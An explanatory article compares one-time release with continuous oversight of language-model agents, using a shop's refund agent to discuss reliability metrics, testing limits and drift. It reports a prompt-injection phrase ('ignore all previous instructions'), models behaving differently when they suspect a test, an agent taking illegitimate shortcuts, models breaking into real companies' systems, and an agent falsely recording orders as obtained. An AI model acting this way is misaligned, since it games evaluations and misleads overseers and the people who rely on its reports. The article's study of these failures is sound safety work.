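# Continuous oversight versus one-time deployment of autonomous language-model agents

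## What is the difference between releasing an agent once and overseeing it continuously?

A language-model agent is a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, that works towards a goal by repeatedly choosing actions, carrying them out through software tools and reading the results. Businesses use such agents to write code, answer customers and investigate faults in computer networks. In one-time deployment, an organisation tests the agent, releases it, and then leaves it unchanged and largely unwatched unless something visibly breaks. In continuous oversight, the organisation keeps watching, limiting and changing the agent for as long as it runs. Many engineers who write about agents favour continuous oversight. Others answer that constant supervision is expensive, often misses problems, and adds little when the task is narrow.

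### The agent loop

An agent differs from a chatbot in that it works in a loop. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes a cycle in which the model plans, acts, observes the result and adjusts, until it finishes the task or needs a person's input. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, counts a system as an agent only if it has such a loop.

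Take an online shop whose customer-service agent can issue refunds. A customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked and asks for the money back.

1. The software around the model sends it the customer's message, the shop's instructions and a list of available tools.
2. The model produces a request to look up the order. The software runs the lookup and returns the record: one kettle, 45 dollars, delivered nine days ago.
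3. The model compares the record with the refund rules in its instructions, which allow 30 days for damaged goods, and produces a request to refund 45 dollars.
4. The software checks that request against whatever limits the shop has set, makes the payment and returns a confirmation.
5. The model writes a reply to the customer. The reply contains no further tool request, so the loop ends.

OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents*, which uses a similar refund agent as an example, lists this among the usual ways for a run to end, along with errors and reaching a maximum number of turns. The model only produces text, and other software turns some of that text into payments. Most of what people mean by supervising an agent happens between those two steps.

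Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya (2026), in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a survey of agent designs, write the cycle down formally. At each step t the agent receives an observation Oₜ, which covers only part of the true state of the world (the order record, say, but not the kettle). It then updates its memory:

Mₜ = μ(Mₜ₋₁, Oₜ, Zₜ₋₁, Eₜ₋₁)

Here Z is the model's reasoning and E the feedback from its last action. The model draws new reasoning from the memory and the observation, Zₜ ~ P(Zₜ | Mₜ, Oₜ), and draws an action from the reasoning and the memory, Aₜ ~ π(Aₜ | Zₜ, Mₜ). The sign ~ means that the model samples from a range of possible outputs, so two customers with identical cracked kettles may get different answers. If the shop also lets memory carry over from one customer to the next, the agent that answers in June is no longer in the state that the shop tested in January, even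 if nobody has modified it.

### The harness

The harness is the software around the model. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) defines it as including the loop, the tools, the management of what the model sees, and the guardrails. Usage varies; Reid and colleagues, for example, assign tools and memory to a separate "scaffold". Under the broader definition, the refund agent's harness includes its written instructions, the lookup and refund tools, any memory of earlier conversations, its permissions, the points at which a person must approve something, and a log.

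Some of these parts are much stronger than others. A shop can write "never refund more than 100 dollars" into the instructions, or it can build the refund tool to reject any larger sum. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's digital and media regulator, favors the built-in limit for higher-risk actions. A model may fail to follow the instruction, but the tool will reject the larger refund whatever text the model produces.

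### Releasing once

One-time deployment is modeled on how ordinary software and certified products are released. A manufacturer tests a kettle against a standard, obtains approval, sells it, and checks it again only if customers complain. Under this approach, the shop would test its refund agent on a few hundred old complaints, get a manager's approval, switch it on, and review it again only when a customer or an accountant complains.

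This picture of modern software is rather out of date. Firms that run online services have long monitored their programs and rolled back bad versions, a practice known as DevOps, or MLOps where machine learning is involved. The older pattern survives more in how organisations buy agents than in how engineers build software. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), which concerns small and medium-sized companies, describes a recurring failure in which an organisation buys a tool, grants it access, sends staff a short training link and waits for productivity to rise. It recommends starting with a one-page charter that specifies the agent's human owner, its allowed and forbidden actions and the procedure for shutting it down.

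An agent deployed once can still have limits. A refund ceiling that the shop builds in before release continues to apply when nobody is watching.

### What continuous oversight adds

Continuous oversight comprises orchestration, safeguarding and re-engineering. Orchestration means dividing tasks among agents, tools and people, and deciding when each acts. In OpenAI's guide, one agent reads the customer's message and passes order and refund matters to another agent, which has the refund tool. The conversation can also go to a human, for example when the agent has failed several times to understand what the customer wants. A shop can set up these routes once, but continuous oversight also involves changing them later. For example, staff may notice that the agent mishandles returns from abroad and take those cases back.

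Safeguarding means limiting what an agent can do and stopping or reversing harmful actions. OpenAI's guide gives the example of a customer who types an order to ignore all previous instructions and refund 1,000 dollars. Several checks, some using language models and some using simple rules, examine the message before the refund tool can run. The guide also advises builders to rate each tool's risk by whether it can change anything or only read, whether its effects are reversible, and how much money is at stake. It recommends pausing or calling a person before the riskiest tools run. All of these safeguards can be in place on release day, but an alarm for a sudden jump in refunds achieves little unless a person or other software is there to respond.

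Re-engineering is any change to the agent's model, instructions, tools or workflow after release. Sometimes the need is obvious, as when the shop shortens its refund window. *Architecting AgentOps Needs CHANGE* (Biswas, Bhatt and Vaidhyanathan, 2026) describes a subtler case, using a hypothetical support agent called Alice. After thousands of conversations, Alice begins to offer partial refunds and goodwill gestures that the approved guidelines do not cover, and customer satisfaction rises. The company then adopts a policy that prioritizes consistency over personal treatment, and has to replace Alice with a successor that keeps only some of what Alice had learned. The example shows a weakness in fixing an agent only when customers complain, because a customer who receives an overgenerous refund does not complain.

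Re-engineering can also mean removing parts of the harness. Anthropic points out that a harness encodes assumptions about what the model cannot do alone, and that these become outdated as models improve.

### Control, oversight and where the person stands

*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) distinguishes control from oversight. Control happens before or during operation and aims to prevent failures. Oversight happens at the level of governance or after the fact, and often works by detecting failures, repairing them or creating incentives to avoid them. For an agent that issues refunds, a refund ceiling is control, while a manager's Monday review of last week's refunds is oversight. Continuous oversight, in the broad sense common among engineers, includes both. Manheim and Homewood add that oversight prevents failures only if it leads to control. A manager who finds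 forty wrong refunds but has no power to change the agent cannot prevent more of them.

Control can work without a person if engineers can specify in advance every situation that matters. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a car's fuel injection, which runs too fast for anyone to supervise. Aircraft autopilots combine fixed limits on altitude and speed with a person who can intervene, and medical infusion pumps do the same with limits on dose and flow rate. A refund agent's outputs are easy to limit, but its inputs are harder to limit than those of any of these systems, because it reads free text from strangers and nobody can list beforehand what they will write.

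When people oversee an agent, the timing of their involvement matters most. Under step-by-step approval, a person must agree to an action before the agent takes it. In OpenAI's developer tools, for example, a model can still choose to cancel an order, but the run pauses until someone approves or rejects the cancellation. This protects each transaction if the person reads the request, but that isn't a safe assumption. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts.

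Under supervision by interruption, the agent acts without asking while a person watches and can stop it. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that in Anthropic's interpretation of how people use that same coding agent, new users approve each step, while experienced users let it run and step in when something goes wrong. Supervision by interruption seems sensible for an hour-long programming job but suits refunds badly. A refund may go through in a second or so, so the watcher can stop the next one but hardly the current one. Manheim and Homewood argue more generally that such supervision works only if the person understands the system and can act before the harm occurs.

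With review afterwards, someone reads the log, or a sample of it, and corrects the customer's account or the agent. This doesn't stop the individual action, but it may well be enough for 45-dollar refunds.

These forms of oversight can be combined. Anthropic's coding agent has a mode in which the user approves a whole plan and can still interrupt while the agent carries it out. IMDA sets out four levels of human involvement, from approval of every action to audit after the fact. At one of the middle levels, a person approves only critical steps, such as a payment above a set amount. A shop could let its agent issue refunds under 50 dollars, with a weekly review, and require a manager's approval for any above 500 dollars.

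### How engineers state the continuous view

Biswas and colleagues write that reliability "cannot be certified once at deployment and forgotten". They argue that even DevOps and MLOps fall short, because versioning an agent's first prompt captures where the agent started but little of what it has learned since. This argument depends heavily on the agent continuing to learn, so it would mostly not apply to a refund agent that runs on a fixed model and keeps no memory between customers.

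In *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026) survey agents that help run computer networks and cloud services. They argue that such systems should be considered "as a continuous process, not as a one-time deployment", because models and prompts become outdated, tools change or disappear, and the underlying data drifts, sometimes unnoticed. They recommend routine evaluation, with retraining or recalibration where necessary. In *Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry*, Levy and Berger (2026) discuss agents that office staff build for themselves without engineers. They argue that these agents can degrade without anyone noticing long after release, even if no user has edited them, and propose scheduled checks. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) also calls for repeated evaluation over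 time.

*Beyond Component Testing* (2026) favours checks on the running system over "treating release as the end of validation", but it regards these checks as one necessary layer that cannot replace the evidence gathered earlier.

These positions are not findings. Biswas and colleagues have not tested their framework, though they suggest using simulations to do so. Bilal and colleagues reviewed other people's work. Of the 28 studies of language-model systems that they audited directly, only 13 concerned operational systems, and none demonstrated broad control of a live network without people. Testing the position would require running the same refund agent on similar customers under both regimes, then measuring the cost of the supervision and the errors it prevented.

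### The ground between

Hardly anyone defends either extreme. Bilal and colleagues say that treating autonomy as binary is a recurring mistake. They describe a ladder of autonomy in which each rung specifies which tools let an agent read, which let it change something, and which checks it cannot bypass. The refund agent only looks up orders on a low rung, drafts refunds for staff to send on a higher one, and pays small refunds itself on a still higher one. IMDA recommends continuous monitoring after release but concedes that continuous human oversight of all agent workflows becomes impractical at scale.

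With a better model, developers still have to decide how closely to oversee an agent. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, treats autonomy as a design decision separate from capability. Developers can make a very capable agent consult its user before every step, or let a less capable one run alone on a simple, well-defined task.

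The current dispute is over how much oversight agents need, for which tasks, and for how long, although the law sets a minimum for some uses. OpenAI's guide recommends keeping a person involved in large refunds until confidence in the agent has grown. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026) describes agents that repair faults in a very large network and that gain or lose authority automatically. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes something closer to the old certificate, a profile that records what an agent may do and how well its operator has contained it at one point in time. The profile expires after a set period, or sooner if certain events occur. The shop's approval, for example, might last six months unless the model, the refund tool or the returns policy changes. Because the shop could miss a change, such as a supplier's unannounced update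 to the model, it would still need some monitoring.

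## Can tests before release show how an agent will behave in use?

A shop that deploys a refund agent without continuous oversight has to rely on tests before release to learn how the agent will behave. The usual test measures only the share of tasks the agent completed correctly. From a score of 90%, the shop can't tell whether the agent always fails on the same few kinds of complaint or fails at random on all of them. It also can't tell whether odd wording causes failures, or whether a failure means wrongly refusing a refund for a kettle or sending money to a stranger.

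Researchers at Princeton University tried to measure these missing properties in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They looked at how aviation, nuclear power and similar industries judge dangerous machinery, and divided reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They use "safety" to mean only how often an agent breaks its rules and how much damage follows, and they leave out deliberate attacks. Their twelve metrics would apply to the refund agent roughly as follows.

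| Dimension | Metric | A refund agent that does well |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | succeeds every time on a given complaint, or fails every time |
| Consistency | Types of action | uses the same mix of lookups, refunds and messages on each run |
| Consistency | Order of actions | takes those actions in the same order |
| Consistency | Resources | needs about the same time and money on each run |
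| Robustness | Faults | still succeeds when the order lookup times out |
| Robustness | Environment | still succeeds when the database changes its date format |
| Robustness | Prompt | still succeeds when the same request comes in other words |
| Predictability | Calibration | is right about 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence |
| Predictability | Discrimination | reports more confidence in its correct refunds than in its wrong ones |
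| Predictability | Brier score | keeps the squared gap between confidence and result small, which takes both calibration and discrimination |
| Safety | Compliance | follows its rules, such as checking who the customer is |
| Safety | Harm severity | does little damage when it does break a rule |

### Fifteen models, five runs each

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks. In τ-bench, the agent serves a simulated airline customer and can look up and change bookings. It passes only if the database ends up in the correct state. Earlier work had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the Princeton team used only the other 26. The team also used 165 questions from GAIA, which require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. People typically answer more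 than 90% of GAIA's questions correctly.

Each model attempted every task five times. The researchers used another model to reword each task five ways, made tools fail with a probability of 0.2, and changed the names and data formats the tools used. Agents rated their own confidence when they finished, and a language model checked the records for broken rules. The team set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks words, to zero for models that allowed it. Runs still varied somewhat, because servers do not always carry out the arithmetic in the same order. A shop that runs its agent at a higher temperature may see more variation than the study did.

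Over those two years, accuracy rose much faster than reliability. Calibration improved noticeably and the newest models broke far fewer rules, but consistency hardly changed. Agents that could solve a task often failed on another attempt, and larger models were frequently no more consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they have more ways of approaching a task. Agents also tended to choose the same types of action in each run but in a different order, which makes their work harder to audit.

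Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the most recent models did worse. The shop needs good discrimination if it wants its agent to pass doubtful cases to staff. An agent that reports 70% confidence on every refund and gets 70% of them right is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores don't show which refunds to check.

In the robustness tests, most models coped well with broken tools and altered formats, but many were still sensitive to rewordings that left the meaning unchanged. This is a problem for an agent that reads free text from strangers, and a test that includes only one wording of each complaint would miss it.

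These findings have limits. Two benchmarks cover a small part of what agents do, and the researchers ran each in only one harness, so the same models might score differently in a shop's own software. A language model judged whether agents broke the rules. Choosing and weighting the metrics is partly a matter of taste, and the overall reliability score deliberately excludes safety because an average could hide a rare disaster. Models released since May 2026 may do better.

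People who write their own tests can misjudge an agent if some of the tasks are faulty. When the researchers scored agents on all 50 airline tasks, including the faulty ones, most looked less predictable than on the 26 sound ones. An agent that confidently does the right thing looks overconfident when the answer key is wrong.

### Two agents with the same score

It is tempting to think that reliability will look after itself as models get better, since an agent that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent. The Princeton researchers accept this for perfect accuracy and point out that current agents are far from it. Below 100%, two agents with the same score can behave very differently, and the metric for outcome consistency captures the difference. For each task t, let pₜ be the share of runs in which the agent succeeded. Over T tasks,

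C = (1/T) Σₜ (2pₜ − 1)²

A task scores 1 if the agent always solves it or never solves it, since 1² and (−1)² are both 1. It scores 0 if the agent solves it half the time, and (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.6² = 0.36 if the agent solves it 4 times in 5.

Two refund agents could both score 80% on a hundred test complaints and still differ in consistency. Suppose agent A handles eighty complaints correctly on every run and always fails on the other twenty, so its consistency is 1. Agent B gets each of the hundred right on four runs out of five, so its consistency is 0.36. If the shop reads through A's twenty failures and finds that they are all returns from abroad, it can send such returns to staff. B may get any complaint wrong on any day, so the shop can't tell in advance which ones to send to staff.

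Five runs are rather few for this purpose, and they inflate the agent's score on average. If B's true success rate is 0.8 on every task, the shop should expect to measure a score of 0.36 + (4 × 0.8 × 0.2)/5, or about 0.49, instead of 0.36. The excess shrinks as the number of runs grows.

Consistency also decides what a success rate means over repeated attempts. Researchers use pass@k for the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k for the probability that all k do. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

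pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pass^k = pᵏ

For an agent with p = 0.9, pass@8 is 99.999999% and pass^8 is 43%. A programmer who can run eight attempts, check them and throw away the bad ones may care mostly about pass@k. The shop can't throw away a refund it has already paid to the wrong person, so it needs something closer to pass^k.

The two measures differ only when an agent's failures are random. An agent like A, which solves the same 90% of tasks every time and never solves the rest, scores 90% on both measures, however many attempts it gets. An average success rate of 90% doesn't show whether the shop's agent fails at random or always on the same tasks, so the shop has to run the same tasks repeatedly to find out.

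According to *Beyond accuracy* (2026), which compares British and European documents on AI in public services, a guide from audit offices recommends running the same prompt several times. In an example from the UK government's testing framework, a system passes if reviewers judge more than 80% of sampled outputs acceptable. That may be reasonable for drafts that an official will read, but an agent that acted alone and succeeded 80% of the time on each case would get eight cases in a row right only about 17% of the time.

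### Long tasks

The refund agent needs only a few steps, but a programming agent may take hundreds, and small error rates compound. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and a run succeeds only if every step does, a 100-step run has about a 37% chance of success (0.99¹⁰⁰). To succeed in 90% of such runs, the agent would need to get about 99.9% of its steps right.

This calculation assumes that every step carries the same risk, that errors are independent, and that one error ruins the run. Real agents often violate all three assumptions. The last is usually the most pessimistic, since agents read the results of their actions and can correct mistakes. If an agent corrects four errors out of five, the rate of uncorrected errors falls to 0.2% per step and the success rate over 100 steps rises to about 82%. Errors may also cluster in a few runs. In the extreme case, 1% of runs go wrong at every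 step and the rest have no errors, so the success rate is 99% both for each step and for the whole task.

The calculation can also be too optimistic. A mistaken conclusion early in a run stays in the text that the model reads later, and may make further mistakes more likely. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* describes Microsoft's Bing Chat, which became erratic in long conversations in 2023 until Microsoft limited their length. Bing Chat was an old chatbot, not an agent, but it shows why testers should test an agent meant for six-hour runs at that length instead of inferring its behaviour from a hundred five-minute runs.

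### What a spotless test record allows

Suppose the shop tests its agent on 300 complaints and finds no failures at all. The agent may still fail in about 1% of cases. If the true failure rate is f, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests is (1 − f)ⁿ. The largest failure rate that a clean record leaves open, at 95% confidence, is the one that solves

(1 − f)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

The answer is f ≈ 0.00994, just under 1%. Statisticians approximate this with the "rule of three", which puts the upper limit at about 3/n after n clean tests. Over 10,000 live refunds, a failure rate at this limit would produce about 100 bad ones. The true number could well be zero, but the shop can't rule out 100 on this evidence. To lower the limit to one failure in 10,000, it would need about 30,000 clean tests.

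Testing alone is impractical for ruling out very rare disasters. The Princeton researchers cite the aviation target of at most one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, test flights would have to run for about three billion hours without one to show that a system meets that target.

Even the 1% limit holds only if the 300 tests are independent, they resemble live cases, and the grader catches every failure. Repeated runs of the same task are not fully independent. Running sixty complaints five times each gives 300 runs but samples only sixty situations. If the agent passes them all, up to about 5% of complaints could still be of a kind it gets wrong. For the 26 airline tasks in the Princeton study, the same calculation gives about 11%. Repeating tasks shows how consistently an agent handles them, but new tasks are needed to show how it handles others.

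The assumption that tests resemble live use is the hardest to defend. If the shop's staff invent the test complaints, they will probably write clearly, include the order number and ask for one thing at a time, which customers won't do. The Princeton researchers note that engineers traditionally define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a set period under set conditions. This requires an agreed definition of failure, a description of the demands the system will face, and limits on its operating conditions. They argue that none of these exists yet for language-model agents in general, since an agent may encounter web pages, tools and instructions that nobody listed in advance.

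### Models that suspect a test

All these calculations also assume that the agent behaves the same way in a test as in use. Test awareness, or evaluation awareness, is a model's recognition or suspicion that it is being tested. It may make the model more careful than usual, and may also lead it to produce the behavior it predicts the testers want to see.

In some tests, models now commonly suspect that they are being evaluated. The UK government's AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes the wider problem. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs of one test.

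The figure does not prove that the model behaved differently, let alone better, in those runs, because a model can consider that it may be in a test without believing it, or believe it without acting on it. The figure also comes from one test, and interpreting it fully requires knowing how often the same model considers this possibility during real work. If a model suspects a test everywhere, it can't use that suspicion to tell tests from real work.

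The rate at which models treat an exchange as an evaluation varies enormously with the test and the method of counting. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026), which studied a different question, found that 11 of 15 models did so in fewer than 5% of cases under every condition. It counted only what models wrote in their reasoning, but models can also register a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of six models, and in all six it separated test prompts from ordinary ones better than chance.

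Anthropic has tried to count the cases that matter most, those in which a model's awareness of being tested shapes a choice, by looking inside the model as well as at its written output. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 reached the threshold on this measure in 43% of audit transcripts, against 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little idea of how, or how much, the model's behaviour changed in those transcripts. The objection seems right, because readers of a safety assessment need to know whether the model would have done something worse if it had not suspected a test, and a count of transcripts does not show that.

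Experiments that change a model's beliefs about testing come closer to an answer, but their results differ. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports an informal experiment in which Claude Fable 5.2, a sibling of Mythos 5.2, was given a task with a tempting illegitimate shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same change lowered the rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 only from 57% to 53%. The comparison covers a single task and a single added line, which peralice picked as the most "telling" of the prompt changes in an earlier post, and peralice calls the result very tentative. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reports an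 effect in the same direction, with covert harmful behaviour increasing when researchers removed test awareness and decreasing when they injected it.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises work by Knecht and colleagues (2026), who inserted or deleted statements of test awareness in the reasoning of openly available models. The models' answers changed slightly at most.

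By contrast, in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) of OpenAI found that all six models they compared did worse in safety tests than in comparable real work. The agents were carrying out long tasks and had to decide what to do when they met a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for made a large one. Correct and incorrect descriptions of the aim moved the success rate in opposite directions. The gap was largest for the models that most often guessed the aim wrongly. A wrong guess might lead to worse behaviour if, for example, an agent took a locked folder for a test of persistence and tried to get round the lock.

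So a safety test can make an agent look better than it is, or worse. A shop could allow for a known bias by demanding a higher score, but it can't correct for a bias whose direction it doesn't know. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

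Models also make the opposite mistake and take the real world for a test. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) examines incidents in which testers told Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access. A misconfiguration had connected them to the internet, and they broke into real companies' systems. Anthropic concedes that its audits before release had not led it to expect misalignment this severe. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), written after a similar incident in AISI's tests, advises evaluators to count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning treats the setting as simulated. This is sensible, because a model's belief that it is being tested doesn't make its bad behaviour less worrying if it can't reliably tell tests from real use.

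The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that testing before release can no longer be the centre of efforts to control models like Mythos Preview, and that gradual release, live data and repeated authorisation must take over much of that role. But Mythos Preview is a very capable general model with wide freedom of action, so a refund agent may not need the same treatment.

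### Testing a narrow agent thoroughly

Defenders of one-time deployment can reply that most of these difficulties grow with the breadth of the task. The refund agent has two tools, a written policy and short runs. Staff can check afterwards whether each refund was correct, so failure is clearly defined. The shop's records also show the kinds of requests the agent will receive. The refund agent therefore fits the traditional engineering picture of reliability much better than an agent that browses the web freely.

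Such an agent can also be tested much harder than with a single pass over tidy examples. The shop could draw 1,000 complaints at random from last year's records and run each of them five times. It could then reword them, make the order lookup time out, and change the date format. If the agent handled all 1,000 correctly, the upper limit on its failure rate on similar complaints would be about 0.3%. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* adds that testers should set minimum results before the runs begin and keep the measures separate, so that a good score on one can't hide a bad score on another. It also suggests extra runs where results vary or mistakes are serious. AISI has released optstop, a tool that automates part of this by repeating tests where the results are uncertain and stopping where they have settled.

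Tests built from real records should also give a model fewer reasons to suspect it is being tested. In OpenAI's deployment simulation, a new model continues past user conversations that have been stripped of identifying details. OpenAI has extended the method to agents that use tools, but does not consider it sufficient alone. Its *How we measure alignment* (2026) also lists fixed tests, deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour, and monitoring after release.

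The Princeton results give the reply some support. Reliability improved moderately on the structured customer-service tasks of τ-bench and barely on the open-ended questions of GAIA. The Princeton researchers suggest that structure may make consistent behaviour easier, though they allow for other explanations. But for every model, the most common rule violation on τ-bench was an incorrect charge or refund, which is the kind of error the shop worries about.

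The harness can limit losses that testing can't rule out. If the refund tool rejects anything above 50 dollars, and the tests are consistent with up to 100 wrong refunds in 10,000, the shop's direct losses from them can't exceed 5,000 dollars. The shop may decide that accepting this risk is cheaper than paying someone to watch the agent. The cap doesn't protect customers whom the agent wrongly refuses, so the shop would have to test for those mistakes separately.

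Fraud is harder to test for, because last year's complaints came from people writing to human staff. Once customers learn that a certain phrase gets a refund from the agent, more of them will use it, and the live complaints will stop resembling the sample. The limit on the failure rate also applies only to the agent the shop tested, so it no longer holds if the supplier updates the model or the shop rewrites its returns policy.

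## Why do agents have to be changed after release?

The shop's refund agent can start to behave differently even if nobody at the shop has changed it. Drift is any change in an agent's behaviour or success rate after release, whether it comes from the model, the tools, the agent's memory or the people who write to it.

People have argued about drift more than they have measured it. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 355 papers on building and maintaining agents and found many controlled evaluations but much less evidence from sustained operation. The most detailed evidence comes from suppliers' accounts of their own faults and from a handful of agents that have run small businesses in public view.

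### When the supplier changes something

The most obvious reason is that the model behind an agent has to be replaced. Suppliers release better versions and eventually withdraw old ones, so even a shop that would rather keep its tested agent has to move it to a model it hasn't tested. The new model may be better on average but interpret the shop's returns policy differently, and organisations report that new models break workflows that used to work.

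A model can also get worse while keeping the same name. In *A postmortem of three recent issues*, Anthropic traced poor answers that some Claude users received in August and early September 2025 to three bugs in the systems that run its models. One bug initially sent 0.8% of requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers meant for very long inputs. After engineers made a routine change to how they spread traffic across servers, the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Users affected once were likely to have their next request sent to the wrong servers too, so one shop might have had a run of bad refund decisions while another saw nothing wrong.

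Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Complaints began in early August, but they looked like the usual variation in feedback, and the company didn't start investigating until late in the month. Its privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read.

A shop would have trouble seeing such a decline too. Suppose its agent's success rate falls from 95% to 90%, and the shop tests the agent each week on a fresh sample of 100 complaints. The standard error of the difference between a score from before the drop and one from after it is

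√(0.95 × 0.05/100 + 0.90 × 0.10/100) ≈ 0.037

or 3.7 percentage points, so a 5-point drop could easily be chance. With 1,000 complaints a week the standard error is about 1.2 points, and the drop is hard to miss.

In the spring of 2026 Claude Code got worse again, this time because of its harness. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes. In one, made in March, engineers lowered the default reasoning level from high to medium because the agent sometimes thought for so long in high mode that the screen seemed frozen. Their tests had suggested only a slight loss of intelligence, but users noticed, and Anthropic reversed the change a month later.

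The second change was supposed to clear the agent's old reasoning once, when a user came back after more than an hour away. A bug made the software clear it at every turn for the rest of the session, so the agent kept working while losing the record of why it had chosen its approach. The faulty code had passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of tests, and use by Anthropic's staff. Engineers took more than a week to find the cause. The third change was a new line in the agent's instructions.

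Continuous checks detect only the kinds of failure that someone has thought to measure. After the 2025 bugs, Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and continuous checks on its live systems. Half a year later, its evaluations and its staff's own use of the product again failed, at first, to reproduce the problems users were reporting.

Developers who used the same models directly, through their own harnesses, were not affected by the 2026 problems. A team that builds its own harness therefore has one fewer source of drift, but it has to maintain that harness. All three faults came from attempts to improve the product, and some people see such failures as a reason not to change a working agent.

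### A harness that no longer fits the model

A harness can also become outdated when the model improves. Suppose the shop told its agent to summarise every complaint before acting, because an older model lost track of the details. A newer model may not need the summary, and writing one may waste time or leave out something important.

Well-documented cases of an old rule holding back a new model are hard to find. The nearest involves a new rule, which Anthropic added to Claude Code's instructions in April 2026. A new model, Opus 4.7, wrote at greater length than its predecessor, so engineers limited it to 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, 100 words in a final reply. Several weeks of internal testing showed no harm. After the release, engineers ran a broader set of tests, removing one line of the instructions at a time. One test showed that the line caused a 3% drop for both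 Opus 4.7 and the older Opus 4.6, and they withdrew it four days after releasing it. This shows how a rule that corrects one habit can do damage elsewhere that the usual tests miss.

Removing old parts is also risky. In December 2024, Anthropic patched a fault that occasionally discarded the most probable next word. Engineers removed the patch in August 2025, believing they had fixed the underlying problem, but the patch had been hiding a deeper bug, which then affected users. A shop that removes old instructions from its refund agent takes a similar risk and should rerun its tests afterwards.

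### Tools, memory and attackers

Ge and colleagues note that changes to an agent's interfaces can alter behaviour that its developers had already accepted. This may be one of the milder causes of drift, since most models in the Princeton tests still performed well when tools were renamed and data formats changed. The dangerous changes are those that leave the data looking valid. Suppose a courier used to write 3 December as 12/03 and now writes 03/12. An agent that still reads the month first will read the delivery date of a kettle that arrived last week as 12 March and refuse the refund as far too late, without any error message appearing.

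An update can also arrive while an agent is partway through a job. Anthropic's Claude Research, in which a lead agent assigns searches to several others, had this problem. According to Ge and colleagues, its engineers ran the old and new versions side by side and moved traffic over gradually so jobs under way could finish.

An agent's own memory can cause its behavior to drift. Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that puts agents in charge of real businesses, set up an agent called Vendo to buy supplies for a Fortune conference in June 2026. About 25 Fortune editors and reporters sent it requests. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* that Vendo lost track of several orders and recorded items as obtained when they weren't. It then ordered everything the night before the conference, and the goods barely arrived in time.

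A false note can do more harm than a missing one, because an agent that finds no record of an order may check, while one that reads "bought" has no obvious reason to. False notes also accumulate. If the refund agent saves 20 notes a day and 1% of them are wrong, it will have about six false notes after a month, and it will read all six before each decision if it consults its whole memory. Testing a fresh copy with an empty memory won't show the effect of these notes. Biswas and colleagues propose saving dated snapshots of what an agent has learned, so that engineers can replay its history and see where a habit came from.

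Attackers also adapt, trying one trick after another until something works. Journalists at The Wall Street Journal did this in late 2025 to a shopkeeping agent from Project Vend. The project is one of the fullest public records of what happens when people keep repairing an agent that runs a business.

### Project Vend's first month

In the spring of 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for paying. The agent, named Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices, kept notes and talked to customers over Slack, a workplace messaging service. It could also ask Andon's staff to restock the shelves. It was instructed to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

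Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how Claudius lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind. When tungsten cubes became popular in the office, it quoted prices without looking up what they cost and sold them at a loss. For a time it told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist.

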